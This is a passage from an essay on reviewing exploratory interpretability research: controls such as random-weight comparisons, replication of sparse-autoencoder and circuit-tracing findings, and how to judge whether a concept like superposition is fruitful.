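Many authors who use these venues also post preprints on arXiv, the main free repository for papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, which moderates submissions but does not peer review them. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in every subject. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

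闻乐 (2026) reported for the technology outlet QbitAI that a paper arXiv's moderators reject still counts toward the limit of two submissions a month, and that an older limit of three active submissions at a time remains in force. Submissions to the main artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years. ArXiv complained in particular of thin papers with a narrow scope and of "salami" papers, which split one piece of research into several papers.

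The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that large collaborations can get around the limit by taking turns, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The limit has also not yet reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put October's total at about 42,000. This is not very surprising, since most researchers never write three papers in a month.

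Few exploratory researchers will reach the limit itself, which allows a lone author 24 submissions a year, twelve times TMLR's allowance. It would matter to someone who wanted to post every small finding separately, as Anthropic does in its updates. The April 2024 issue had nine items, which one person would need five months to submit as separate papers. Grouping related findings in one report would solve this, and readers might well prefer it.

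Moderators' suspicion of thin papers is a more serious problem. A paper on one family of neurons is narrow by design, and a moderator with thousands of submissions to get through may mistake it for part of a larger study that was split up to produce more papers. Authors can help by explaining why the finding stands on its own. But because a rejection now uses up half of the month's submission allowance, some will post on a forum instead. That closes off at least one route to formal review, since the Alignment Journal requires every submission to be on arXiv or another standard preprint server, with exceptions only for types of paper that the server does not accept.

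## Checking that a reported pattern is real and can be found again

Readers of a descriptive report usually have to judge it from some pictures and a label such as "curve detector", without a score to compare with other results. The pattern might come from the network, but it might also come from the method, the input or the researcher's choice of examples. Interpretability researchers have been misled by all three, and the studies that found these errors show fairly clearly what to check.

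### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn most trust a test they call the signal of structure. The signal is structure in the observations that cannot come from measurement or any other outside source, and so must reflect something in the object of study, even if nobody understands it yet. They compare it to statistical significance, where researchers start with a hypothesis and test whether chance could explain the data. Here, researchers start with a pattern nobody predicted and reject chance because the pattern is far too intricate.

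A researcher who notices a pattern lists everything that could have produced it, then rules out every candidate except the network. The list should include at least chance, the method that made the picture, the input the network was processing, the network's design (which shapes its activations even before training), and the researcher's selection of examples.

Robert Hooke's drawing of cells clearly shows a real pattern. A microscope can add flares and distortions, but row after row of small walled chambers does not come from the lens, from chance, or from a long search through uninteresting specimens.

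Curves appear in the five-by-five grids of weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors. The input cannot be their source, because the weights are fixed and a researcher can read them without showing the network any image. The method used to display the weights is also unlikely to have created the curves, since it does little more than colour in the numbers. The network's design is not responsible either, because an untrained network of the same design would have random numbers in these grids.

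The pattern could still be due to chance or selection. If the signs of the 25 weights were independent coin flips, any particular arrangement would turn up in about one grid in 34 million (2²⁵). Many arrangements would look like some sort of curve, so a curve would appear by chance more often than that. But the curve also has to match the angle at which the neurons respond most strongly to images, across the whole family, and no plausible amount of searching would produce that by luck.

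Passing the test shows that the network contains something to explain. Olah and Jermyn accept that people could still disagree about what it is. For example, Fel and colleagues later reinterpreted the curve neurons as fragments of a larger structure.

The argument's weak point is its list of alternative explanations, because researchers can only rule out explanations they have thought of. Olah and Jermyn raise the same difficulty against summary statistics in a young field. An intricate pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance, but its intricacy does much less to rule out a source that is itself intricate, such as a photograph.

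### Saliency maps and the image underneath

Olah and Jermyn use saliency maps as a cautionary example. A saliency map can look highly structured, but some of that structure can come directly from the input image, such as a photograph of a bird.

The simplest saliency map is the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

which measures how much a small change in each pixel of the image x would change the score S that the network gives a class. Other methods alter the gradient to get a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values on the way back through the network, and another method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the value of the pixel.

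Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran the random-weight test that Leavitt and Morcos used as an example. They randomised the network gradually, from the output down. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels. It reached more than 95 percent accuracy on those images but did no better than chance on new ones, so it had learned no real relationship between images and labels for a saliency map to reveal.

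Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as they should. But guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they still highlighted plausible parts of the image when the labels were meaningless.

The results for gradient times input are the most worrying for anyone who judges maps by eye. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map. But when they took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the class, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Multiplying by the input explains much of this. Where a pixel is zero, the product is zero whatever the network does, so the map for a handwritten digit on a black background will show the digit's outline for any network.

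The test also has limits. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for the trained network and a map for a random one might both highlight the digit. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

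Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map which ignores the network cannot explain it. But they argue that a method can fail the random-network test because of the images chosen for it, and that the test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't separate good methods from bad ones. A reviewer who asks for a comparison with a random network should therefore also ask whether the correct map would look different from the random network's map.

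### The tanh penalty

Anthropic's experience with one way of training sparse autoencoders is a good reason not to conclude from saliency maps that researchers should distrust pictures and rely on numbers.

The usual penalty for keeping most features at zero is proportional to each feature's strength f, so it also makes the active ones weaker than they should be, a problem known as shrinkage. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of February 2024, Adam Jermyn and three colleagues described replacing the penalty with

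(A/B) tanh(Bf)

This is roughly Af, the usual penalty, when f is small, but it levels off at A/B when f is large. Weakening a strong feature therefore barely reduces the penalty.

The team evaluated the new autoencoders on two standard metrics, the average number of active features and how much of the model's performance remained when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations. The new autoencoders offered a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin. But when the team examined the features, they were much harder to interpret. Many more features were active very often, the most common of them on over 10 percent of inputs. The team could not fix this despite considerable effort, and wrote that the approach "no longer seems promising".

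Anyone who reported only the two numbers would have recommended the method. But later results support inspection less than the usual account of this case suggests. In the August 2024 update, the team reported that the problem had disappeared. Their best guess was that other changes to the training recipe had fixed it, but they had not tested which ones. By the January 2025 update, the tanh penalty was part of Anthropic's standard setup. The team had been right about the autoencoders they inspected but too pessimistic about the penalty.

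They also quantified their inspection. In one test, the language model Claude sees several texts that activate a feature, then has to predict which of two nearly identical sentences also activates it. Only one of the two sentences involves a particular concept, such as sarcasm. In another test, Claude sees examples for two features and has to match a new text to the correct feature.

The team's choice among these measures was somewhat circular, because they kept the ones that improved along with the training loss, which combines reconstruction and sparsity. They had already drawn a wrong conclusion about tanh from similar numbers. But they made this comparison only among ordinary autoencoders of different sizes and training lengths, where experience gave them reason to trust the loss.

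### One neuron, three meanings

The most common evidence for what a neuron means is a list of the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) showed that such lists can be badly misleading in BERT, an early language model from Google.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the model's final layer followed a different pattern in each dataset. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who had looked only at the Quora questions could easily have labeled it a song neuron.

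To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and recorded whether each had a pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether a set belonged to a neuron, a random direction in the model's activations, or neither.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
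| Strongest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators agreed on the patterns far more often than they did for random sentences, so the patterns were not just imagined. But random directions were as easy to interpret as neurons, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a neuron was a special unit. Neurons also had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text.

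Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of this to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to be neighbours and have something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one collection have little in common with the furthest sentences in another.

The bottom row of the table also shows that individual annotators reported a pattern about a third of the time when looking at random sentences. A researcher who works alone and browses a few dozen neurons without comparing them with random sentences should therefore expect to find several meanings that are not there.

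This objection is weaker for the curve detectors, because those neurons responded to curves in ImageNet photographs, artificial drawings and rotated pictures, which are in effect different datasets.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In a neuroscience experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because saliency methods, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

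The best evidence on autoencoders comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family and made copies with random weights. They trained autoencoders on both and randomly picked 100 features from each. Another language model described each feature from examples, then used its description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated the feature.

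In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so they were not high for everything. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which fits an earlier result from Anthropic, where similar scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

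Heap and colleagues suggest that some of the structure comes from language. Suppose the list of numbers x that represents a word is a mixture of a few properties out of many, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A layer with random weights W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

Although the directions have changed, z is the same, so an autoencoder may well recover it. In that case the features are real properties of the text that have merely passed through the network. Something similar happens when the outline of a bird shows up in a saliency map. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations sparser, and they could not tell which effect matters more.

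They did find a difference that the scores missed. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to a single token has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has H = 3. In trained models this spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while in the random models it stayed low. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

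Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead. They first tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version of the data, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, mostly those that occurred most often, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

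They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. The restricted versions scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a simple classifier used their features to detect a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used the features to edit one fact in the model without disturbing others.

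These figures are a little less damning than they look. The restricted version that did best in most tests could still move each feature's direction d away from its random starting point d₀, as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed above 0.8. This allows

d = 0.8d₀ + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to d₀, so training could still add a good deal of structure. With completely fixed directions, the explained variance of one type of autoencoder fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score of another fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. On the other hand, fixed directions did as well as trained ones at detecting concepts in at least one setting. Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of the scores and not of autoencoders in general, and the evidence supports that reading.

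### What a reviewer can ask for

Given these failures, a reviewer can make four requests of a purely descriptive paper, none of which requires a benchmark or a competing method.

The most useful check is to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. Some methods pass, finding little or nothing there. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way of finding readable features in the raw activations of language models, and its appendix reports the same search on untrained copies of three models. Two of the copies had none of the 175 features being searched for, and the third had 11. A separate open-ended search of the third copy found one candidate feature, a meaningless group of tokens that included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". Readers can therefore be much more confident that the features in the trained models come from training.

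The equivalent check for a circuit is to compare it with random sets of components. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. Six of its 16 attention heads, working without the others, scored 0.953 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Random sets of six averaged 0.869, and 8 out of 200 did at least as well as the circuit. If the same proportion holds for all 8,008 possible sets, about 320 of them would do at least as well. The score alone would therefore have made the six heads look much more special than they are, and the paper reasonably bases its case on both the high score and a clear division of labour among the heads.

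A reviewer can also ask for a random sample of features alongside the chosen ones. The sample does not have to be large. If a researcher checks n features and a proportion p of them fit their labels, the margin of error is roughly

±2√(p(1 − p)/n)

If 80 of 100 features fit, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, which is precise enough for most purposes. The experience with BERT suggests drawing each feature's examples from more than one dataset and including some that activate it only moderately.

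Blind labelling guards against researchers seeing the pattern they hope to find. Nick Cammarata's blind sorting of the curve images was a good start. The BERT annotation went further by including random sentences as decoys. Blind annotators can still see patterns that aren't there, and decoys let researchers measure how often that happens.

Last, authors should disclose how many features they looked at, how they picked the ones in the paper, which data they used, and what they tried that did not work. This takes almost no effort, and it is the only one of the four requests that reviewers cannot replace with an experiment of their own. Choosing striking examples is fine as long as readers know how many candidates they were chosen from.

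Random controls can be more expensive. Each autoencoder in Korznikov and colleagues' study took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. A small group can usually afford that, but training an autoencoder on a leading company's model would cost much more. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a more demanding standard, in which researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, quantify its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternative explanations of the computation. That is a good goal for mature claims, but exploratory researchers often have no alternative explanation yet. They can still use a random network as the alternative, since setting one up requires no theory.

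Most of the answers to these requests are counts, which fit easily into a conference rebuttal.

### Reproduction and replication

Controls show whether a pattern means anything, but readers also want to know whether other people would find it. Reproduction and replication establish different things about a descriptive finding. Reproduction means getting the reported result again with the original code, data and model, while replication means getting it with an independent implementation or in a different model.

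Several Distill articles made reproduction unusually easy by linking to notebooks that ran in the browser and regenerated a diagram without any setup. Distill's editors called this "active reproducibility". By August 2018, more than 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3 percent of those who viewed the articles with these links. That is far more people than look at the code for most papers, but the editors did not report how many of them ran or changed anything.

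A successful reproduction shows that the code produces the published picture from that model. It catches missing steps and mislabelled figures, but not bugs in the code or a misleading choice of examples, because rerunning the same code on the same examples repeats both. Readers learn more from a notebook when they run it on their own images, which the authors did not select.

An independent implementation in the same model removes the risk of a shared bug. For sparse autoencoders, it also raises the question of what counts as finding the same feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random initialization. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features.

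Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way to break up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Reviewers should therefore expect a paper about a single striking feature to report whether the feature reappears after retraining the autoencoder. Many true features might not reappear every time, so a feature that fails to reappear may still be real, but one that keeps appearing is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

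Replication can also explain a result that the original researchers found puzzling. Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" reported that most features in very wide autoencoders hardly ever fired and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda's replication showed that these features all responded to nearly the same direction in the input, and that this direction was the same across training runs with different random seeds. In the February 2024 update, Adly Templeton and colleagues traced this to a training problem. The features had apparently never come to represent anything useful, and training had pushed them towards weights that mostly kept them switched off.

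Finding the same pattern in a different model supports the broader claim that the pattern is a regular result of training, not a peculiarity of one network. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how networks develop during training, argues that most circuit analysis examines only one model, often at a single point in its training. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically do not know whether GPT-2 medium has it, or whether GPT-2 small would still have it if trained from a different random seed.

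In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked again for several known circuits, including the one for indirect object identification that Wang et al. had described in GPT-2 small. They searched Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at up to 154 training checkpoints per model. They required each circuit to keep at least 80 percent of the model's performance on the task.

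The algorithm for indirect object identification tended to be similar in models of different sizes. Heads that copy the correct name to the output appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in all of them. The heads that performed each function sometimes changed during training, but the algorithm stayed the same. One type of head lowered the score of the correct name in GPT-2 small, which hurt performance, but lowered the score of the wrong name in Pythia, which helped.

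Tigges and colleagues therefore replicated the general account but not the specific components. An exploratory paper should make clear whether its claim is about one network or many. "Head 9 in layer 9 copies names" can be true of one network even if no other network has a matching head, but one example is very weak evidence that "Language models copy names with heads like this one." Comparisons between models also need consistent methods, as the conflicting papers about permutations showed.

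### Goodfire rebuilds circuit tracing

In 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, along with a study that applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goodfire, an interpretability company, then rebuilt the method for GPT-2 small. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a useful case because it tries the method on a task that other researchers had already explained by different means.

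Circuit tracing relies on a cross-layer transcoder. Most layers of a transformer contain a block of neurons, and the transcoder learns to imitate all these blocks with sparse features. Each feature reads the input to the block in one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that block and all later ones. Researchers can draw a graph of how the features active on a given prompt affect each other and the model's answer.

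Goodfire trained its own transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text, with 49,152 features for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. On average, 79 features are active at a time. Token accuracy, roughly how often the transcoder's imitation of GPT-2 small predicts the same next token as the original, is 59 percent. Goodfire describes these figures as consistent with Anthropic's. It also wrote its own code to build and prune the graphs, but used Anthropic's open-source tools to display them.

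The task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023 Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons in GPT-2 small that work together to raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire built a graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 features with the most influence on each of the ten likeliest answers, which gave 160 before removing duplicates. For each feature, it calculated the effect on every possible answer t as

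effect(t) = (a Σ dᵢ) · uₜ

where a is the feature's activation, dᵢ is the direction it adds at layer i, and uₜ is the direction that the model reads as a vote for t. It repeated this for about 100 starting years and compared the results with the texts that activate each feature most.

| Feature | Effect on the predicted year | Where it is most active in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Raises years after 12, and especially after 60, almost regardless of the starting year | On later years in passages full of dates |
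| 461858 | Works only for starting years 6 to 14; raises years from 10 to about 30 and lowers later ones | Before the larger numbers in a sequence |
| 349410 | Works only for starting year 11; raises years around 11 | Before numbers under 30 in dates, timestamps and forum posts |
| 402486 | Works only for starting years under 27; raises early years and lowers late ones | Before numbers under 31 in citations and legal documents |
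| 399423 | Raises even years when the starting year is odd | Before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons" |

The results partly match the earlier work. The method found features that favour larger numbers without the laborious experiments that Hanna and colleagues needed, and the plotted effects look broadly similar. But the effects of the neurons in the 2023 work changed with the starting year, while those of Goodfire's most influential features mostly did not. Feature 425104, for example, would support an answer of 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Other features looked more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison, and feature 402486 pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

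Part of the difference may come from how the features were selected. Goodfire chose all its features from one prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many, so it is not surprising that several of Goodfire's features work only for years near 11. Goodfire acknowledges this and says it hand-picked the features in the article for their clear or interesting interpretations. That disclosure is honest, but it does not tell readers how many of the other features made no sense.

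The method may be responsible for the rest. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint post from five organisations including Anthropic and Goodfire, attribute the narrow features to training that rewards transcoders for sparsity. They report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a model. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry, but circuit tracing shows a collection of lookup features for addition. The curve features that sparse autoencoders found in InceptionV1 seem to have a similar problem.

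Goodfire's two kinds of evidence also disagree for many features. The texts that activate feature 425104 most strongly suggest that it tracks the later year in a sequence, but its calculated effect hardly depends on the starting year. Goodfire could not explain this, but suggested that calculating the effect of one feature in isolation misses how features interact. The disagreement makes the more speculative interpretations hard to accept. For example, Goodfire describes feature 399423 as a general representation of opposition that covers both "pros and cons" and odd and even numbers. This could be right, but it is the kind of neat explanation that the BERT study warns about, and Goodfire did not test it by changing the feature.

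The replication succeeded in the limited sense that an outside team rebuilt the method, got similar technical figures and found features relevant to the task. Their work did not establish that these features are the units GPT-2 small computes with, and if anything the comparison with the older study makes that less likely.

### Findings in closed models

Goodfire's work could not confirm anything about Claude either, because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights. No one outside the company can carry out even the simplest reproduction of a finding about Claude's internals.

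Open models make up for some of this. Lindsey and colleagues list several implementations of circuit tracing besides Goodfire's. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship released a library that works with Google's Gemma 2 2B and with small Llama and Qwen models, and the research group EleutherAI wrote another. By the time of the post, people had used the website Neuronpedia to make more than 7,000 graphs without needing their own hardware.

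These efforts found mechanisms like those Anthropic had described in Claude. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B first activates features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin", though it also has shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. This is decent evidence that models do some reasoning in two steps and that circuit tracing can detect it. It also makes the corresponding claim about Claude more believable, since Anthropic is not the only group to find such steps with this method.

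The more interesting claims have weaker support. Lindsey and colleagues concede that findings in small models are often less "exciting" than those from Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a small model shows no sign of a sophisticated behaviour, researchers cannot tell whether the original finding was mistaken or the small model is not capable enough. The replications were also not entirely independent, because Anthropic staff co-wrote the post and one of the main tools came out of the company's fellowship.

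Outsiders can still test some consequences of a claim about a closed model. An account of how Claude works out an answer should predict which prompts will make Claude fail, and anyone who can use the model can try those prompts. A wrong prediction would count against the account, but a correct one wouldn't prove it, since a different mechanism might cause the same failures.

Companies could help by running the controls that outsiders cannot. Anthropic could publish a random sample of features next to the ones it selects, report how many features reappear when it retrains the autoencoder, and repeat each analysis on an open model where possible, as some of its recent updates have done. It could also let critics specify a test in advance, then publish the result whatever it is. Readers would still have to trust the company to run the test properly, but the company would no longer choose which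 examples they see.

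## Judging whether a new concept is fruitful

Controls and replications can show that a pattern is real, but not whether it was worth finding. Much of the value of exploratory work lies in its concepts. A concept like "superposition" can lead other researchers to notice things and run experiments they would not otherwise have thought of. Philosophers call such a concept fruitful. Reviewers would like to reward fruitful concepts, but they have to decide within months, and the research a concept leads to may take years to appear.

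### Fruitful concepts and fruitful theories

In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap listed four criteria for explication, his term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, the new concept should be exact, simple, similar enough to the old one to serve the same purpose, and fruitful. By "fruitful" Carnap mainly meant that scientists can use the concept to state many general laws and can connect it with theories they already trust.

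Carnap gave the example of "fish", a word that once covered whales in ordinary speech. Zoologists adopted a concept that excluded whales because it was more useful for biology. The new concept was an improvement even though it matched ordinary usage less well. In Carnap's view, no replacement is the correct one, but a concept can be more or less fruitful for a given purpose.

Thomas Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) names five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful theory should "disclose new phenomena or previously unnoted relationships among those already known". Kuhn calls this criterion less standard than the others but especially important when scientists actually choose between theories.

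Later philosophers disagree about how broadly to define fruitfulness. Schindler (2017), in *Theoretical Fertility McMullin-style*, notes that people now usually call a theory fertile if it makes successful new predictions, and contrasts this with Ernan McMullin's more permissive notion. Ivani (2019), in *What we (should) talk about when we talk about fruitfulness*, defines fruitfulness as the capacity of a whole research programme to develop, which one can assess from its research questions and its methods for tackling them.

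In exploratory interpretability, a new concept often leads to a method or a question before a prediction. Conceptual fruitfulness is therefore better defined broadly, as the degree to which a concept leads to further questions, methods and findings.

### Truth, fruitfulness and the decision to pursue an idea

An explanation can be true without being fruitful. In their paper on the philosophy of interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer. A record of every calculation the network performs on an input would match perfectly. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that such a record compresses nothing and predicts nothing new.

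A false theory can also be useful for a while. Eighteenth-century chemists wrongly thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston, but Kuhn notes that their theory could explain why metals are much more alike than their ores, which the rival oxygen theory could not.

Whether an idea deserves more work now is a separate question, which philosophers call pursuit-worthiness. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) builds on Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting an idea and pursuing it. Pursuing an idea means making it more precise, applying it to new cases and testing it, which does not require believing it. The nineteenth-century chemist Edward Frankland, for example, would not accept the atomic theory as true but used it "as a useful ladder".

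Whether a concept is worth pursuing also depends on how much work it takes. Duerr and Fischer suggest that scientists weigh what they could learn, and how likely they are to learn it, against the effort required. A fruitful concept may not be worth pursuing this year if the next experiment requires training an autoencoder on a very large model, while a doubtful one may be worth pursuing if the experiment takes only a weekend. Ideally, an experiment will be informative whatever the result. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Fischer argues in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* that experiments need this kind of assessment as much as theories do.

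Publishing a paper lets other researchers decide for themselves whether to accept its ideas or spend money pursuing them. It doesn't oblige anyone to do either, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for less promise than a funder would.

### Four questions to ask at submission

Nobody can observe future results, but a reviewer can look for signs of promise in the paper itself.

*Does the concept separate cases that people had run together?* Carnap's work on evidence is a good example. Scientists say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H in two senses:

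P(H | E) > t, meaning that H is now likely (above some threshold t)

P(H | E) > P(H), meaning that H is more likely than it was

If a test result raises the chance of a rare disease from 1 to 20 percent, it confirms the disease in the second sense, because it makes the disease more likely, but probably not in the first, because the disease is still unlikely. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this paradox arises from mixing the two senses, which Carnap himself had done in parts of the first edition of his book.

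The term "polysemantic" distinguishes neurons in a similar way. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to dog heads facing either way, and another responds to cat faces and car fronts. Both respond to pictures that look quite different, but only the second is polysemantic, because cat faces and car fronts are unrelated. Authors should be able to show a pair of cases like this and explain why the difference matters.

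One test of a new concept is whether another researcher can apply it without the author's help. A definition is easier to apply if it specifies what to exclude. For example, Olah and colleagues do not count a neuron as a curve detector if it uses curves to find circles or spirals, or if it responds to straight lines or sharp corners. A reviewer could take ten neurons from the supplementary material, label them using only the definition, and compare the labels with the authors'. *What Should We Do in Science?* lists several definitions of pursuit-worthiness, including one by Shan that also includes repeatable practice, along with more testable problems across more fields.

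One sign that a concept is fruitful is that it suggests an experiment nobody previously had a reason to run. Olah and colleagues had not expected to find high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Some neuroscientists told them that biologists might now be able to look for the same feature in real brains. Authors should describe an experiment of this kind and state which result would count against their concept.

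*Does it replace several descriptions with one?* The weights between curve detectors rotate with the angle the detectors prefer. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, and the word lets a researcher describe one pair of neurons and the rotation instead of describing every pair. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a measure for the benefit of explaining observations x₁ to xₙ together, which they call co-explanation:

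log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose an explanation E gives each of two observations a probability of 0.5 and the pair a probability of 0.4. If the observations were independent under E, the pair would have a probability of 0.25. The ratio of 0.4 to 0.25 is 1.6, and its logarithm is positive, which means that E links the two observations.

This last question is the easiest to satisfy with a weak concept, because a very vague one can cover almost anything. The second and third deserve more weight, since reviewers can try a definition for themselves and see whether a proposed experiment could fail. A paper does not need good answers to all four.

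### Superposition from 2020 to 2026

Superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, is a good test case for these questions because people have worked with it for more than six years.

Olah and colleagues introduced superposition in March 2020 with the example of a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. To their surprise, the next layer does not contain another pure car detector. The network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs. They suggested that this saves neurons, since later layers can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. They also explained that there is room to store features this way because a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially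 many that are nearly at right angles.

A reviewer in 2020 could have seen that superposition was more than a new name for polysemantic neurons, because it proposed a cause for what researchers had observed. The car neuron was also evidence against an obvious alternative, that the network was unable to separate cars from dogs, because it had already done so one layer earlier. The essay suggested two lines of work, "unfolding" networks into pure features and training networks that do not mix features. But it described only one circuit in detail and gave no way to measure superposition, so another researcher would have struggled to apply the concept. The idea was promising, but nobody could have known how common superposition was or whether anyone could undo it.

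"Toy Models of Superposition" made the idea much more precise in 2022. A simplified version of its smallest case, which stores two features in a single number, shows how. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The table compares three solutions by their expected squared error, summed over both features.

| What the network does | Expected error | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
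|---|---|---|---|
| Stores one feature and ignores the other | p | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Stores both with opposite weights, 1 and −1 | 2p² | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Stores their average | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | 0.25 |

With opposite weights, the network makes a mistake only when both features are active and cancel out. This is the best of the three solutions when p is below one third, and by far the best for rare features. This made the 2020 remark about cars and dogs quantitative. Carnap thought scientific concepts often develop this way, from "warm" to "warmer than" to a temperature in degrees.

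By September 2022, a reviewer could also have seen from outside replications that other people could use the concept. It was still unclear whether real language models behaved like the toy ones.

A year later, "Towards Monosemanticity" reported readable features that came close to the unfolding hoped for in the 2020 essay. But a reviewer who knew the 2021 study of BERT could have objected that readable features are weak evidence that a tool has found what the network stored.

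Some of the benefits appeared later still. In Anthropic's July 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Olah returned to the team's 2021 analysis of small transformers. The team could not extract features in 2021, so it identified attention heads that copy words by checking whether certain matrices had positive eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches some directions. Olah could now describe the same heads directly in terms of features. A copying head turns a feature X into "say X", and a previous-token head turns X into "the previous token was X". An induction head, which continues repeated sequences, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. The same vocabulary describes all three kinds of head and explains why the eigenvalue test worked.

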